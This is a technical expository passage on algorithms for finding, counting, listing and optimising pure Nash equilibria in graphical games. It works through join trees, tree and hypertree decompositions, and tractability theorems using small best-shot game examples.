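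Graham's elimination procedure shows that the cycles in the 3-SAT game's hypergraph come from the way clauses share variables. For each clause, P and Q have the same hyperedge, {C,P,Q}, so the procedure deletes one copy. P and Q then belong to only one hyperedge, so it removes them, leaving {C}. {C} lies inside the clause player's hyperedge, so the procedure deletes it. C now belongs only to the clause player's hyperedge, so the procedure removes it too, leaving the set of the clause's variables. The game's hypergraph is therefore acyclic exactly when the formula's clauses, taken as sets of variables, form an acyclic hypergraph. This holds for a single clause, but not for the clauses "x or y", "y or z" and "z or x", which overlap in the same ring as the three-player game with no equilibrium.

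A single cycle is easy to handle. In a ring of players, fixing the choices of two adjacent players leaves a path, so α² attempts are enough. But a long formula produces many interlocking cycles. In the example with 100 variables and 400 clauses, there are 1,200 links between variable players and clause players. A tree on those 500 players would have only 499 links, so at least 701 links close a cycle. Fixing the choices of all 100 variable players breaks every cycle and leaves each clause player in a separate group with a P and a Q. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to fix those choices, about 10³⁰, and trying them all is the same as searching exhaustively for an assignment that satisfies the formula.

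## How is an equilibrium found when the network is tree-like?

If the dependency hypergraph is acyclic, exhaustive search is unnecessary. An algorithm can move along the join tree and, at each node, delete the combinations of strategies that do not fit the tables it has already processed. Gottlob and colleagues adapted this method from one Yannakakis published in 1981 for database queries.

### The join-tree algorithm

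Each node of the join tree holds one player's relation, the list of combinations in which that player is best-responding. Choose any node as the root. Two rows *match* if they give the same choices to the players they share. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Work from the leaves up to the root. When all of a node's children are finished, delete every row of the node that has no matching row in one of the children.
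2. Look at the root. If its table is empty, the game has no pure equilibrium. Otherwise it has at least one.
3. To read off an equilibrium, pick any remaining row at the root, then a matching row in each of its children, and so on down to the leaves.

When a node is finished, a row remains in it exactly when its choices can be extended to everyone below so that every player whose table lies below is best-responding. This holds at a leaf because there is nothing to extend. At any other node, a remaining row has a match in every child, and each match extends further down by the same argument. These extensions cannot conflict, because a player who appears in the subtrees of two children also appears in the node itself, where the row fixes that player's choice. So any row left at the root extends to a full equilibrium. Conversely, the rows that make up an equilibrium match each other everywhere,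 so the algorithm never deletes them.

Take the best-shot game on the path A-B-C-D, with A's table as the root and D's as the leaf. We remove the row 100, in which neither C nor D provides, from C's table because D's table has no row in which both do nothing. B's and A's tables keep all their rows. Two rows remain at the root, so the game has an equilibrium. If we pick 01 there (A does nothing and B provides), the matching rows are 010 in B's table, 101 in C's and 01 in D's, which give the profile 0101. If we pick 10, both 100 and 101 match in B's table, and they lead to the profiles 1001 and 1010.

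After the upward pass, B's table still contains 001, which is not part of any equilibrium because A would start to provide. A second pass, from the root to the leaves, removes it by deleting rows that have no match in the parent's table. Every remaining row then belongs to at least one equilibrium. The same passes can count the equilibria if the tables hold sums instead of yes/no entries.

Each pass compares two tables for each link of the join tree, which has at most n − 1 links. For a path of 100 players, the upward pass needs at most 99 × 16 = 1,584 row comparisons, while exhaustive search would check about 10³⁰ profiles. In general, the running time is polynomial in the size of the payoff tables.

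### Watching the tables empty

We now attach to D a pair of players, P and Q, from the 3-SAT proof. They are content with any action if D plays 1 and play matching pennies if D plays 0. Both have the group {D,P,Q}, so the join tree continues from D's node to P's and then to Q's. P's and Q's tables share only the four rows in which D plays 1, so D's table keeps only the row 01, and the deletions continue from there. Finally, we attach a second such pair to C. The table shows the rows that remain after the upward pass in each case.

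| Table | All best responses | Path alone | Pair attached to D | Pairs attached to C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's (C, D) | 01, 10 | 01, 10 | 01 | 01 |
| C's (B, C, D) | 010, 100, 001, 101 | 010, 001, 101 | 001, 101 | none |
| B's (A, B, C) | 010, 100, 001, 101 | 010, 100, 001, 101 | 010, 100 | none |
| A's (A, B) | 01, 10 | 01, 10 | 01, 10 | none |

With one pair, the equilibria 0101 and 1001 remain, each in four versions because P and Q can then play anything. With two pairs, C's table is empty, because any row in it would need C and D both to provide, and neighbours never both provide in equilibrium. No row in the tables above C's then has a match, so the root's table is also empty and the game has no equilibrium.

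### Choosing among equilibria

When the third step leaves a choice of rows, Gottlob and colleagues pick one that gives the node's player the highest payoff. No other pure equilibrium then gives every player strictly more, because none gives the root's player more. In the game of the two drivers, this rule finds left-left rather than right-right.

This is a weak guarantee. On the star with nineteen spokes, if the centre's table is the root, the rule picks the costlier of the two equilibria, in which all the spokes provide. It does so because the centre gets 1 there, but only 1 − c if it provides alone.

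A *strong* equilibrium is a profile from which no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. Gottlob and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete even if the network is a tree and no player depends on more than three others.

### Networks with cycles

If the hypergraph is cyclic, it has no join tree, but we can build one from larger sets of players. A *tree decomposition* of a graph is a tree with a set of vertices, called a *bag*, at each node. It has to meet three conditions:

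- every vertex is in some bag;
- the two ends of every edge are together in some bag;
- the bags that contain any given vertex form a connected part of the tree.

The *width* of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the *treewidth* of the graph is the smallest width among its tree decompositions. Trees need bags of two vertices, so subtracting one gives them a treewidth of 1.

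The algorithm decomposes the primal graph, which joins all members of a player's group to one another. The bags containing a given vertex form a connected part of the tree, and connected parts that overlap pairwise have a node in common. Vertices that are all joined to one another therefore lie together in some bag, so each player's best-response test can be checked within a single bag. The algorithm lists every combination of choices for each bag, deletes those that fail a test assigned to that bag, and then treats the bags as the nodes of a join tree. If the largest bag has b players, each bag has at most αᵇ combinations, so the running time is about n·αᵇ.

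Consider the best-shot game on a ring of six towns, A to F. The primal graph joins every pair except the opposite ones, A-D, B-E and C-F. Two bags are enough, {A,B,C,E,F} and {B,C,D,E,F}. The tests of A, B and F fit in the bag without D, and those of C, D and E fit in the bag without A. Each bag starts with 2⁵ = 32 combinations, of which seven pass their three tests. The bags share B, C, E and F, and only five combinations of choices for those four players occur in both:

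| B, C, E, F | A | D | Providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | 1 | A, D |
| 0110 | 1 | 0 | A, C, E |
| 1001 | 0 | 1 | B, D, F |
| 1010 | 0 | 0 | B, E |
| 0101 | 0 | 0 | C, F |

These are the five equilibria. The method saves no work on such a short ring, because two bags of 32 combinations make 64, the same as the number of profiles. On a ring of a hundred players, 96 bags of five players are enough, each containing E, F and three consecutive players from the rest of the ring. The method then checks 3,072 combinations instead of about 10³⁰ profiles.

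### Why the bags must hold whole groups

The network has fewer edges than the primal graph, so decomposing it directly can give smaller bags. But there may then be no bag that contains a player and all their neighbours, and that player's test involves all of them. The mutual star, for example, is a tree and can be decomposed into bags that each contain the centre and one spoke, but the centre's test involves all nineteen spokes.

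We can repair such a decomposition by adding to each bag the whole group of every player in it. Daskalakis proves that the result is a tree decomposition of the primal graph. If the network has treewidth k, a bag that held at most k + 1 players now holds at most (k + 1)(Δ + 1). The number of combinations in a bag is at most the product of the sizes of k + 1 payoff tables, which is polynomial in the input size for fixed k. Lampis and Lu showed that smaller bags are enough, which lowers the exponent by a constant factor.

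Daskalakis shows that the running time is still polynomial when the treewidth grows with the number of players n, as long as the treewidth is at most a constant times log n and α and Δ are bounded. This is because a constant raised to a multiple of log n is a fixed power of n.

### Counting tables instead of players

The size of a bag can be misleading. In the complete network, the only possible bag contains all n players, yet the game is easy because one payoff table already lists all their combinations. Gottlob, Leone and Scarcello (1998), in *Hypertree Decompositions and Tractable Queries*, introduced a measure that counts how many tables it takes to cover a bag. A *hypertree decomposition* of a hypergraph is a tree with a root, in which each node has a bag of vertices and a *cover*, which is a set of hyperedges. It satisfies four conditions:

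1. Every hyperedge lies inside some bag.
2. The bags that contain any given vertex form a connected part of the tree.
3. Every bag lies inside the union of the hyperedges in its cover.
4. If a hyperedge in a node's cover contains a vertex that is missing from the node's bag, that vertex does not appear in any bag below the node.

The width of a decomposition is the number of hyperedges in its largest cover, and the *hypertree width* of a hypergraph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. The acyclic hypergraphs are exactly those of hypertree width 1. The fourth condition makes decompositions easier to find but is not needed to solve the game.

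To solve a game with such a decomposition, we join the relations in each node's cover and drop the columns of players outside the bag. A player's test is applied in full only if some node has the player's group in its cover and the whole group in its bag. If no node does, we attach the player's relation as an extra node below a bag that contains the group. The nodes then form a join tree, and we can run the three-step algorithm on it.

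Each row of the join combines one row from each relation in the cover, so if there are k relations with at most r rows each, the join has at most rᵏ rows. No relation is larger than the input, so the time needed is roughly the input size to the power k, whatever the number of neighbours. For example, with two strategies per player, a bag of twelve players has 4,096 combinations, but how large that is relative to the payoff tables depends on how many groups are needed to cover the bag. If one player's group covers it, that player's payoff table has at least 4,096 entries, and processing the bag takes no more work than reading the input. If two groups of six are needed, each table may have only 64 entries, and the work is the square of that. With twelve groups of one player each, each table has two entries, and the work is 2¹² = 4,096.

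On the ring of six, B's and F's groups together cover the bag {A,B,C,E,F}. Their relations have four rows each, and joining them on A's choice gives eight rows instead of 32 combinations. A's relation then removes the row in which F, A and B all do nothing, leaving the same seven rows as before. C's and E's groups cover the other bag in the same way. Since two groups cover each bag, the hypertree width is at most 2, and it is more than 1 because the ring is cyclic.

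In another example, Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello add a sixth friend, Laura, to the game of the five friends. Her payoff depends on George, Pauline and Mary, which makes the hypergraph cyclic. But Frank's and Laura's groups together contain all six friends, so a single bag covered by their two tables is a complete decomposition.

### The tractability theorems

Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello prove that, for every fixed k, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a game of hypertree width at most k has a pure equilibrium, and find one if it does, when the input contains the payoff tables. This holds even if the number of neighbours per player is unbounded. The algorithm follows the steps above. It finds a decomposition, joins the tables in each cover, and runs the join-tree algorithm on the result.

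They also prove that

hypertree width of the dependency hypergraph ≤ treewidth of the interaction graph + 1.

We take a tree decomposition of the interaction graph, cover each bag with the groups of its players, and enlarge the bag to the union of those groups. A bag of k + 1 players then has a cover of k + 1 tables. The enlarged bags containing a player p are still connected. They are the bags that originally contained p or a player whose payoff depends on p. Each such player shares an original bag with p, so the part of the tree where that player appeared overlaps the part where p appeared.

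Games on networks of bounded treewidth are therefore easy too. Small hypertree width covers strictly more games than small treewidth, since the complete network has hypertree width 1 but treewidth n − 1. Neither theorem shows that a game must have small width to be easy. The inequality is not always tight. For example, a tree has treewidth 1, which gives a bound of 2, but its hypergraph is acyclic and so has hypertree width 1.

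### Solving the game in parallel

Extra processors can speed up the upward pass on a path, although some other problems in P seem to need their steps done one after another. In the ordinary upward pass, each table has to wait for the tables below it. On a path, we can instead merge neighbouring tables in pairs, all at the same time, and keep in each merged table only the choices of the players near its two ends. Each round halves the number of tables, so a path of 100 players takes seven rounds instead of 99 steps.

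Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello show that something similar works for all games of bounded hypertree width. They prove that deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is complete for a class called *LOGCFL*. A *context-free language* is a set of strings that follow certain kinds of grammar rules, such as the strings of correctly nested brackets. LOGCFL contains the problems that a computer can translate into recognising strings in a context-free language, using working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. With polynomially many processors, every problem in LOGCFL can be solved in time proportional to the square of that logarithm, which is about 400 for an input of a million symbols. An equilibrium can also be found within the same kind of time bound.

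*Complete* means that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in LOGCFL. This is true even when the network is a tree. The proof turns a logical circuit into a tree-shaped game and adds two players who play matching pennies whenever the circuit's output is false. By this measure, the problem is no harder for any fixed hypertree width than it is on trees.

### Finding the decomposition

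The algorithms above need a decomposition as input. A join tree can be found in linear time. Computing the treewidth of an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, but it is feasible when the treewidth k is small. *An Improved Parameterized Algorithm for Treewidth* (Korhonen and Lokshtanov, 2022) gives an algorithm that finds an optimal decomposition in time 2^(c·k²) times a polynomial in n, for some constant c. This was the first improvement in the dependence on k since a 1991 algorithm whose exponent was proportional to k³.

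A decomposition that is not optimal can be much faster to find. In *Courcelle's Theorem in Truly Linear FPT*, Korhonen, Lokshtanov and Saurabh (2026) cite an algorithm that finds a decomposition of at most about twice the optimal width in time 2^(c·k)·n. They also compute the exact treewidth in time proportional to the size of the graph plus a term that depends only on k, but their algorithm returns only the number, and the equilibrium algorithm needs the decomposition itself.

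Daskalakis points out that a width within a constant factor of the optimum is enough to keep the running time polynomial. That factor can still make a large practical difference. With two strategies per player, the largest bag has 2¹¹ = 2,048 strategy combinations at width 10 and 2²¹ = 2,097,152 at width 20.

Hypertree decompositions are harder to find, and hypertree width was defined to keep the search tractable. Gottlob, Leone and Scarcello first studied an older measure, *query width*, and proved that deciding whether it is at most 4 is NP-complete. They then designed hypertree width, which is never larger than query width and sometimes smaller. For every fixed k, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a hypertree decomposition of width at most k or show that none exists.

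Jiang, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Rerootable Hypertree Decompositions*, describe the search as a chase. A robber stands on a vertex and can run along hyperedges, while k marshals each occupy a hyperedge and block all its vertices. When the marshals announce their next hyperedges, the robber may run before they arrive, but not through vertices blocked both before and after the move. The hypertree width is at most k exactly when k marshals can catch the robber without letting the robber return to vertices they have cleared. On the ring of six, two marshals start on the groups of B and F, which leaves the robber only D. They then move to the groups of C and E. B, C, E and F stay blocked throughout, so the robber cannot leave D and is caught when they arrive.

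An algorithm can decide who wins by considering every set of at most k hyperedges and every region that the set leaves open to the robber. With 100 hyperedges and k = 3, there are 166,750 such sets. The number of sets grows roughly as the k-th power of the number of hyperedges, so the search takes polynomial time for each fixed k but quickly becomes slow as k rises. Jiang and colleagues report that real database queries usually have low width, but this may not hold for games.

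## How are equilibria counted and listed without trying every outcome?

The join-tree algorithm records only whether each row of a table can be extended to the players below it. If it records the number of possible extensions instead, it counts the equilibria in about the same number of steps. It can then use these counts to list the equilibria one by one or draw one at random. With a small change to the arithmetic, it can also find the best equilibrium.

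### Giving every profile a weight

A *Markov random field* is a probability distribution over many variables in which each outcome's probability is proportional to a product of factors, each depending on only a few variables. Daskalakis, in work that became a 2006 paper with Papadimitriou, converts a graphical game into a Markov random field so that standard statistical algorithms can find the game's pure equilibria.

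The variables are the players' choices, and each player contributes one factor, which is 1 if the player is best-responding to the other players and a fixed number ε below 1 otherwise. The weight of a profile is the product of its n factors, which is εᵏ if k players could gain by switching. Equilibria have weight 1 and all other profiles have weight at most ε, so the game has an equilibrium exactly when the highest weight is 1.

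In the best-shot game on the path A-B-C-D, the 16 profiles divide as follows:

| Players who could gain by switching | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of profiles | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The weights therefore add up to

Z = 3 + 2ε + 5ε² + 4ε³ + 2ε⁴.

Dividing each weight by Z turns the weights into probabilities. If ε = 0.1, Z is about 3.25 and the three equilibria together have 92% of the probability. This is why random search on large networks uses a small positive ε. If ε = 0, only the equilibria have any weight, and Z is the number of equilibria.

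The number of equilibria is Z, the total weight of all profiles. Statistical algorithms usually avoid computing Z, because adding up the weights profile by profile takes exponential time and most tasks do not need the total. On a tree-like network, the *junction tree algorithm*, a standard method for Markov random fields, computes Z without going through every profile.

### From yes/no tables to tables of counts

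With ε = 0, the junction tree algorithm is the join-tree algorithm with a count N(r) stored for each table row r. N(r) is the number of ways to extend r to all the players below its node so that every player whose table lies below is best-responding. At a leaf, N(r) = 1. At any other node, the algorithm sums N over each child's rows that match r, then multiplies the sums.

The calculation adds the counts for matching rows within a child because different rows lead to different profiles. It multiplies the sums across children because, once r is fixed, the choices below one child do not restrict those below another. At the root, N(r) is the number of equilibria that contain the row r, so the root's entries add up to the total number of equilibria.

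The table shows the result for the path, with A's table as the root. A second pass, from the root to the leaves, turns each N(r) into the number of equilibria that contain r, which is shown in the last column.

| Table | N(r) after the upward pass | Equilibria that contain the row |
|---|---|---|
| D's (C, D) | 01: 1, 10: 1 | 01: 2, 10: 1 |
| C's (B, C, D) | 010: 1, 100: 0, 001: 1, 101: 1 | 010: 1, 100: 0, 001: 1, 101: 1 |
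| B's (A, B, C) | 010: 1, 100: 1, 001: 1, 101: 1 | 010: 1, 100: 1, 001: 0, 101: 1 |
| A's (A, B) | 01: 1, 10: 2 | 01: 1, 10: 2 |

A's row 10 gets the value 2 because it matches both 100 and 101 in B's table. The root's total is 1 + 2 = 3, as before. The second pass divides each parent's final counts among the child's matching rows in proportion to N. For example, D's row 01 gets 2 because it matches 001 and 101 in C's table, each of which belongs to one equilibrium.

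The tables in the last column are the *clique marginals* of the Markov random field, before division by Z. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another, such as each player's group in the primal graph. The value in each row is the number of equilibria the row belongs to, from 0 for none to Z for all of them. Every table adds up to 3. The tables also show that D provides in two of the three equilibria.

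Daskalakis points out that these tables briefly describe the whole set of equilibria. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when its entry in every table is positive, and the tables are no larger than the payoff tables. In the game with fifty separate pairs of neighbours, each of the 100 tables has two positive entries, both equal to 2⁴⁹, and together the tables describe all 2⁵⁰ equilibria.

If the game has no equilibrium, every entry is 0. The weights then do not define a probability distribution, but the algorithm still works because it divides by Z only at the end. To decide whether an equilibrium exists, each entry needs only one bit, which records whether it is zero or positive. Counting needs longer numbers, but no count exceeds αⁿ, so 101 bits are enough for a hundred players with two strategies each.

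The same recursion works on a tree decomposition of the primal graph. Each combination of choices in a bag starts at 1 if it passes the tests assigned to that bag and at 0 if it fails. Lampis and Lu state their running times only for deciding existence, but their smaller bags also speed up counting. Hypertree decompositions also work. Durand and Mengel (2018), in *Structural Tractability of Counting of Solutions to Conjunctive Queries*, note that the usual kinds of decomposition all make counting complete solutions tractable.

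### Counting on a ring

On a ring, the recursion reduces to powers of a small matrix. In the best-shot game on a ring, a profile is an equilibrium exactly when no two adjacent towns both provide and no three consecutive towns all do nothing. To check both rules while walking round the ring, it is enough to remember the last two choices. These can be 00, 01 or 10, since 11 is forbidden. From 00 the next town must provide, which leads to 01. From 01 it must not, which leads to 10. From 10 it may do either, which leads to 00 or 01. The *transfer matrix* M records these moves, with a 1 wherever a move from the row's state to the column's state is allowed:

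| From / to | 00 | 01 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The entries of Mⁿ count the walks of n moves from one state to another. An equilibrium on a ring of n towns is a walk of n moves that ends in the state where it began. The number of equilibria, a(n), is therefore the *trace* of Mⁿ, the sum of its diagonal entries. For six towns, the diagonal entries are 1, 2 and 2, which count the equilibria in which the first two towns play 00, 01 and 10 respectively. They add up to the five equilibria found earlier.

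The characteristic polynomial of M is λ³ − λ − 1. Every square matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem), so M³ = M + I, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by Mⁿ⁻³ and taking traces gives

a(n) = a(n−2) + a(n−3).

The starting values are the traces of I, M and M², which are 3, 0 and 2. To count equilibria by their number of providers, we can replace the 1 with a variable z for each move in which the new town provides. The recurrence becomes a(n) = z·a(n−2) + z·a(n−3), and the coefficient of zᵏ in a(n) is the number of equilibria with k providers.

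| Towns in the ring | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibria | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| By number of providers | 3 with 1 | 2 with 2 | 5 with 2 | 3 with 2, 2 with 3 | 7 with 3 | 8 with 3, 2 with 4 |

For ten or more towns, a(n) is ρⁿ rounded to the nearest whole number, where ρ ≈ 1.3247 is the real root of λ³ = λ + 1. A ring of 100 towns has about 1.6 × 10¹² equilibria, and the exact number can be found with 98 additions.

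### Listing equilibria with polynomial delay

A ring of 200 towns has about 2.7 × 10²⁴ equilibria. Counting them takes 198 additions, but a computer that printed a billion equilibria per second would need about 84 million years to list them. A listing algorithm can still guarantee a short wait for each new equilibrium.

*Enumerating Homomorphisms* (2009) gives the standard definition of *polynomial delay* for constraint problems. An algorithm lists solutions with polynomial delay if, for some polynomial p and every input of size n, it outputs each solution exactly once, with at most p(n) steps before the first solution and between consecutive solutions. If there is no solution, it reports this within p(n) steps.

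The join tree makes this possible. After the upward pass, the algorithm puts the nodes in an order in which every parent comes before its children, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a remaining row at the root, then go through the other nodes in order and choose for each a remaining row that matches its parent's.
2. Output the resulting profile.
3. Go back to the last node that has a matching row not yet tried with the current choices before it. Switch to that row, choose new rows for all the later nodes, and return to step 2. If no such node exists, stop.

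The procedure never reaches a dead end, because every remaining row has a matching row in each child's table. Different selections of rows give different profiles, so it never outputs an equilibrium twice. Between two outputs, it goes through the tables at most once backwards and once forwards. On the path, it starts with A's row 01 and outputs 0101, then goes back to the root and outputs 1001, then switches rows in B's table and outputs 1010.

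Gottlob and colleagues had already shown that all equilibria of games of bounded treewidth can be computed in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and output. Polynomial delay is a stronger guarantee, because an algorithm that only meets the bound on total time might output nothing until the end.

In some games, finding one equilibrium is easy but listing them all is hard. One example adds a player S with a constant payoff to the game built from a 3-SAT formula. If S plays 0, every other player does best by playing 0, and if S plays 1, the others play the original game. Everyone playing 0 is always an equilibrium, and others exist exactly when the formula can be satisfied. An algorithm with polynomial delay p(n) would output a second equilibrium within 2p(n) steps if one existed, so it would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. *Enumerating Homomorphisms* describes a similar gap for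 a class of constraint problems, where one can find a solution in polynomial time but listing all solutions with polynomial delay would imply P = NP.

### Leaving some players out

Sometimes only certain players' choices matter. In the game of the five friends, George can go to either show in every equilibrium, so the four equilibria include only two combinations of choices for the other four friends. The tables of counts give 4 because summing over George's choices counts each combination twice.

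Listing such combinations is still easy on a tree-like network. An algorithm fixes the relevant players' choices one at a time, checking after each one whether some equilibrium agrees with the choices so far. Fixing a choice only deletes rows from the tables, so the hypergraph stays the same and each check is fast. *On The Power of Tree Projections* (Greco and Scarcello, 2010) studies which constraint problems in general have solutions that can be listed with polynomial delay, including when only some variables are part of the output.

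Counting the combinations is much harder. Durand and Mengel cite a proof that leaving out a single variable can make counting #P-hard, even if the constraints form a tree. The same is true of games with acyclic hypergraphs, because clause players and pennies pairs like those in the 3-SAT game can enforce each constraint. If the left-out player's choice is fixed, the others' combinations can be counted by multiplication. But different choices by that player may allow some of the same combinations, so adding the totals can count a combination more than once.

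### Drawing an equilibrium at random

We can also use the counts to draw an equilibrium uniformly at random. We choose a row r at the root with probability proportional to N(r), then a matching row in each child with probability proportional to that row's count, and so on down to the leaves.

On the path, this picks row 01 at the root with probability 1/3, which leads to 0101. It picks row 10 with probability 2/3, then 100 or 101 in B's table with equal probability, so 1001 and 1010 also have probability 1/3 each. If we ignored the counts and chose between the two root rows with equal probability, 0101 would come up half the time.

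This works on any join tree because the probabilities cancel. A row's N is the product of the sums over its children, and those sums are the denominators of the probabilities at the next step. The probability of a complete selection is therefore 1 divided by the number of equilibria.

Sampling equilibria is useful for questions that a short recursion cannot answer, such as how unequal the payoffs are in a typical equilibrium. Generating random profiles until one is an equilibrium takes far too long in large games. On a ring of 100 towns, a random profile is an equilibrium with probability about 10⁻¹⁸.

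### Finding the best equilibrium

To find the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, we replace sums with maxima and products with sums. Each row starts with the payoff of the player whose table contains it. For each child, the algorithm finds the highest value among the matching rows and adds it to the row's value. The largest value at the root is the highest total payoff of any equilibrium, and we recover the equilibrium by tracing back down through the rows that attained the maxima.

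On the star with nineteen spokes, the centre's table has two rows that can be extended. If the centre provides, its payoff is 1 − c and each spoke gets 1, for a total of 20 − c. If the spokes provide, the centre gets 1 and each spoke gets 1 − c, for a total of 20 − 19c. The algorithm therefore chooses the equilibrium in which the centre provides, because its total is higher, whereas Gottlob and colleagues' rule maximises the root player's payoff and chooses the one in which the spokes provide.

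The substitution works because max and + obey the same distributive law as + and ×. Just as ab + ac = a(b + c), the larger of a + b and a + c is a plus the larger of b and c. Other pairs of operations that obey this law work too:

| Task | For alternatives in the same child | For different children | A best-response row starts as | Any other row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an equilibrium exists | or | and | yes | no |
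| Count the equilibria | + | × | 1 | 0 |
| Find the highest total payoff | max | + | the player's payoff | −∞ |
| Make the lowest payoff as high as possible | max | min | the player's payoff | −∞ |

*A Distributed Algorithm for Optimising over Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria* (Chapman, Farinelli and colleagues, 2010) uses this idea in a method called Valued Nash Propagation. Neighbouring players exchange tables of values without a central computer. One player then picks a best row and passes the choice to its neighbours, who pass it on. The method can maximise the total payoff, the lowest payoff or the product of the payoffs, among other criteria.

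Chapman and colleagues prove that the method finds an optimal equilibrium if the network is a tree, or a tree of groups in which no two groups share more than one player. The recursion on a join tree does not need this limit on shared players, because it adds each player's payoff at only one node. The method is only approximate on networks with cycles, where it found the optimum in 82% to 94% of test runs, depending on the number of players.

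### Equilibria that meet conditions

A *constrained* equilibrium must satisfy an extra requirement, such as a minimum payoff for certain players. *On the complexity of constrained Nash equilibria in graphical games* (Greco and Scarcello, 2009) examines how such requirements affect the difficulty of the problem and, for pure equilibria, identifies restrictions on the network and the requirements under which it has polynomial-time algorithms that also run well in parallel. Bounded treewidth is one such restriction on the network, according to *Constrained Pure Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (Simon and Wojtczak, 2016).

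Requirements on one player at a time are easy to add. To require that player i get a payoff of at least T, we delete the rows of i's relation where i gets less. To fix a player's strategy, we delete the rows of that player's relation where the player uses a different one. The hypergraph does not change, so all the methods above still work, including counting and sampling.

Finding an equilibrium that meets a requirement on all players together can be much harder. Suppose the game consists of separate pairs, X₁ and Y₁, X₂ and Y₂, and so on. Each X always gets 0. Yᵢ gets wᵢ if Xᵢ plays 1 and 0 otherwise, whatever Yᵢ does. Every profile is an equilibrium, and the possible total payoffs are the sums of subsets of the numbers wᵢ. Deciding whether some equilibrium has a total payoff of exactly T is therefore the *subset sum* problem, which is NP-complete, even though the network is just a set of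 separate pairs. If the payoffs are small whole numbers, the problem is easy again, because the tables can keep a separate entry for each possible total, just as we used the variable z to track the number of providers.

Requiring even one player to use a given strategy can make an easy problem hard when the network is not tree-like. In Simon and Wojtczak's games, each player chooses a colour, and the payoff is a bonus for that colour plus the weights of the arcs that arrive from players with the same colour. For example, the colours could be mobile phone operators that offer free calls between their own customers. If the arcs form no directed cycle, there is always an equilibrium, because each player can choose a best response after the players who influence them have chosen. But it is NP-complete to decide whether there is an equilibrium in which a given player has a given colour, even with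 three colours.

With two colours, the problem takes linear time if all the fixed players must have the same colour, say 0. We start with everyone playing 0, except those who can only play 1, and let players switch to 1 whenever they strictly gain. Each switch makes 1 more attractive to others, so nobody wants to switch back. Every player who switches must play 1 in every equilibrium, so the result has as many players playing 0 as possible. If the fixed players must have different colours, the problem is NP-complete.

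Optimal equilibria are harder to compute when players may randomise. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg (2007), in *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, studied mixed equilibria of games on trees with two strategies per player. They constructed a game with whole-number payoffs on a path of three players. In the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, one player chooses strategy 1 with probability √5 − 2, about 0.236. On longer paths, the best equilibrium can require the root of a polynomial of any degree, so it may have no simple exact description. In contrast, the total payoff of a pure equilibrium is a sum of table entries, which the recursion maximises exactly.

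Elkind and colleagues therefore look for an exact equilibrium whose total payoff is within ε of the highest possible. On a path of n players, their algorithm takes time proportional to n⁴P³/ε³, where P is the largest payoff in absolute value. If some equilibrium gives each player at least a required amount, a similar algorithm finds one in which no player falls short by more than ε. These guarantees extend from paths to trees of bounded degree if all the mixed equilibria can be described compactly. *Bounding the Uncertainty of Graphical Games* (Greco, 2012) showed that on general networks, very simple requirements are enough to remove the guarantee that a mixed equilibrium exists and to make computing one intractable.

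## Which networks make finding an equilibrium easy?

The algorithms above are fast on every network of bounded treewidth. Other networks might be easy for a different reason, for instance because influence runs only one way. Jiang and Safari showed that, for networks in which each player depends on at most a fixed number of others, finding an equilibrium is easy exactly when the treewidth is bounded after we delete the players who influence nobody.

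### The theorem

The theorem is about families of networks because any single network is trivially easy. With ten players, for example, trying all α¹⁰ profiles takes polynomial time because the exponent is fixed. A family is easy if one polynomial-time algorithm works for all its networks and for every choice of strategies and payoffs.

Take a network and delete a player who influences nobody, that is, one with no outgoing arcs. This may leave other players without influence, so repeat until every remaining player influences someone. What remains is the *reduced graph*. Jiang and Safari consider families with bounded in-degree that are *recursively enumerable*, which means that a computer program can list their members. They assume that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable (FPT ≠ W[1]), and prove that three statements are then equivalent:

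1. Some polynomial-time algorithm decides whether a game on a network in the family has a pure equilibrium.
2. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable, with the size of the network as the parameter.
3. The reduced graphs, with their arrows ignored, have bounded treewidth.

If all influence is mutual, only isolated players influence no one, so only they are removed and the criterion is bounded treewidth. Square grids are therefore a hard family, since an m × m grid has treewidth m. Finding an equilibrium of the best-shot game on a grid is still easy, because the theorem concerns the hardest payoffs a network allows, not every game on it.

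A family that fails the criterion need not be NP-complete. Marx (2018) points out in *Tractable hypergraph properties for constraint satisfaction and conjunctive queries* that some families of constraint problems are exactly as hard as finding log n mutually adjacent vertices in a network of n vertices. Exhaustive search solves that problem in about n^(log n) steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. The theorem also allows any number of strategies. Daskalakis showed that if that number and the in-degree are both bounded, treewidth can grow like log n without making the game hard.

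### Deleting players without influence

Suppose no other player's payoff depends on u's action. If the game has an equilibrium, the other players are still best-responding after we remove u. Conversely, if the game without u has an equilibrium, we can add u back playing any best response, and no one else has a reason to change. So the game has an equilibrium exactly when the game without u has one.

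This proves the easy half of the theorem. The algorithm deletes players until it reaches the reduced graph, solves the game there with a tree decomposition, and then restores the deleted players in reverse order, giving each a best response. The remaining players keep all their neighbours, because anyone they depend on has influence and so is not deleted.

A network without directed cycles contains a player who influences nobody. A walk that follows arcs forward from any player never revisits anyone, so it must end at a player with no outgoing arc. The deletions therefore remove everybody, and every game on such a network has an equilibrium.

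Take a 10 × 10 grid whose arcs all point right or down, with ten strategies per player. Its treewidth is 10, so any tree decomposition has a bag of at least 11 players, with at least 10¹¹ strategy combinations. Going through the players row by row and giving each a best response takes only 100 choices. This shortcut can determine whether an equilibrium exists, but not how many there are, because a player may have several best responses.

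### Why directed versions of treewidth do not help

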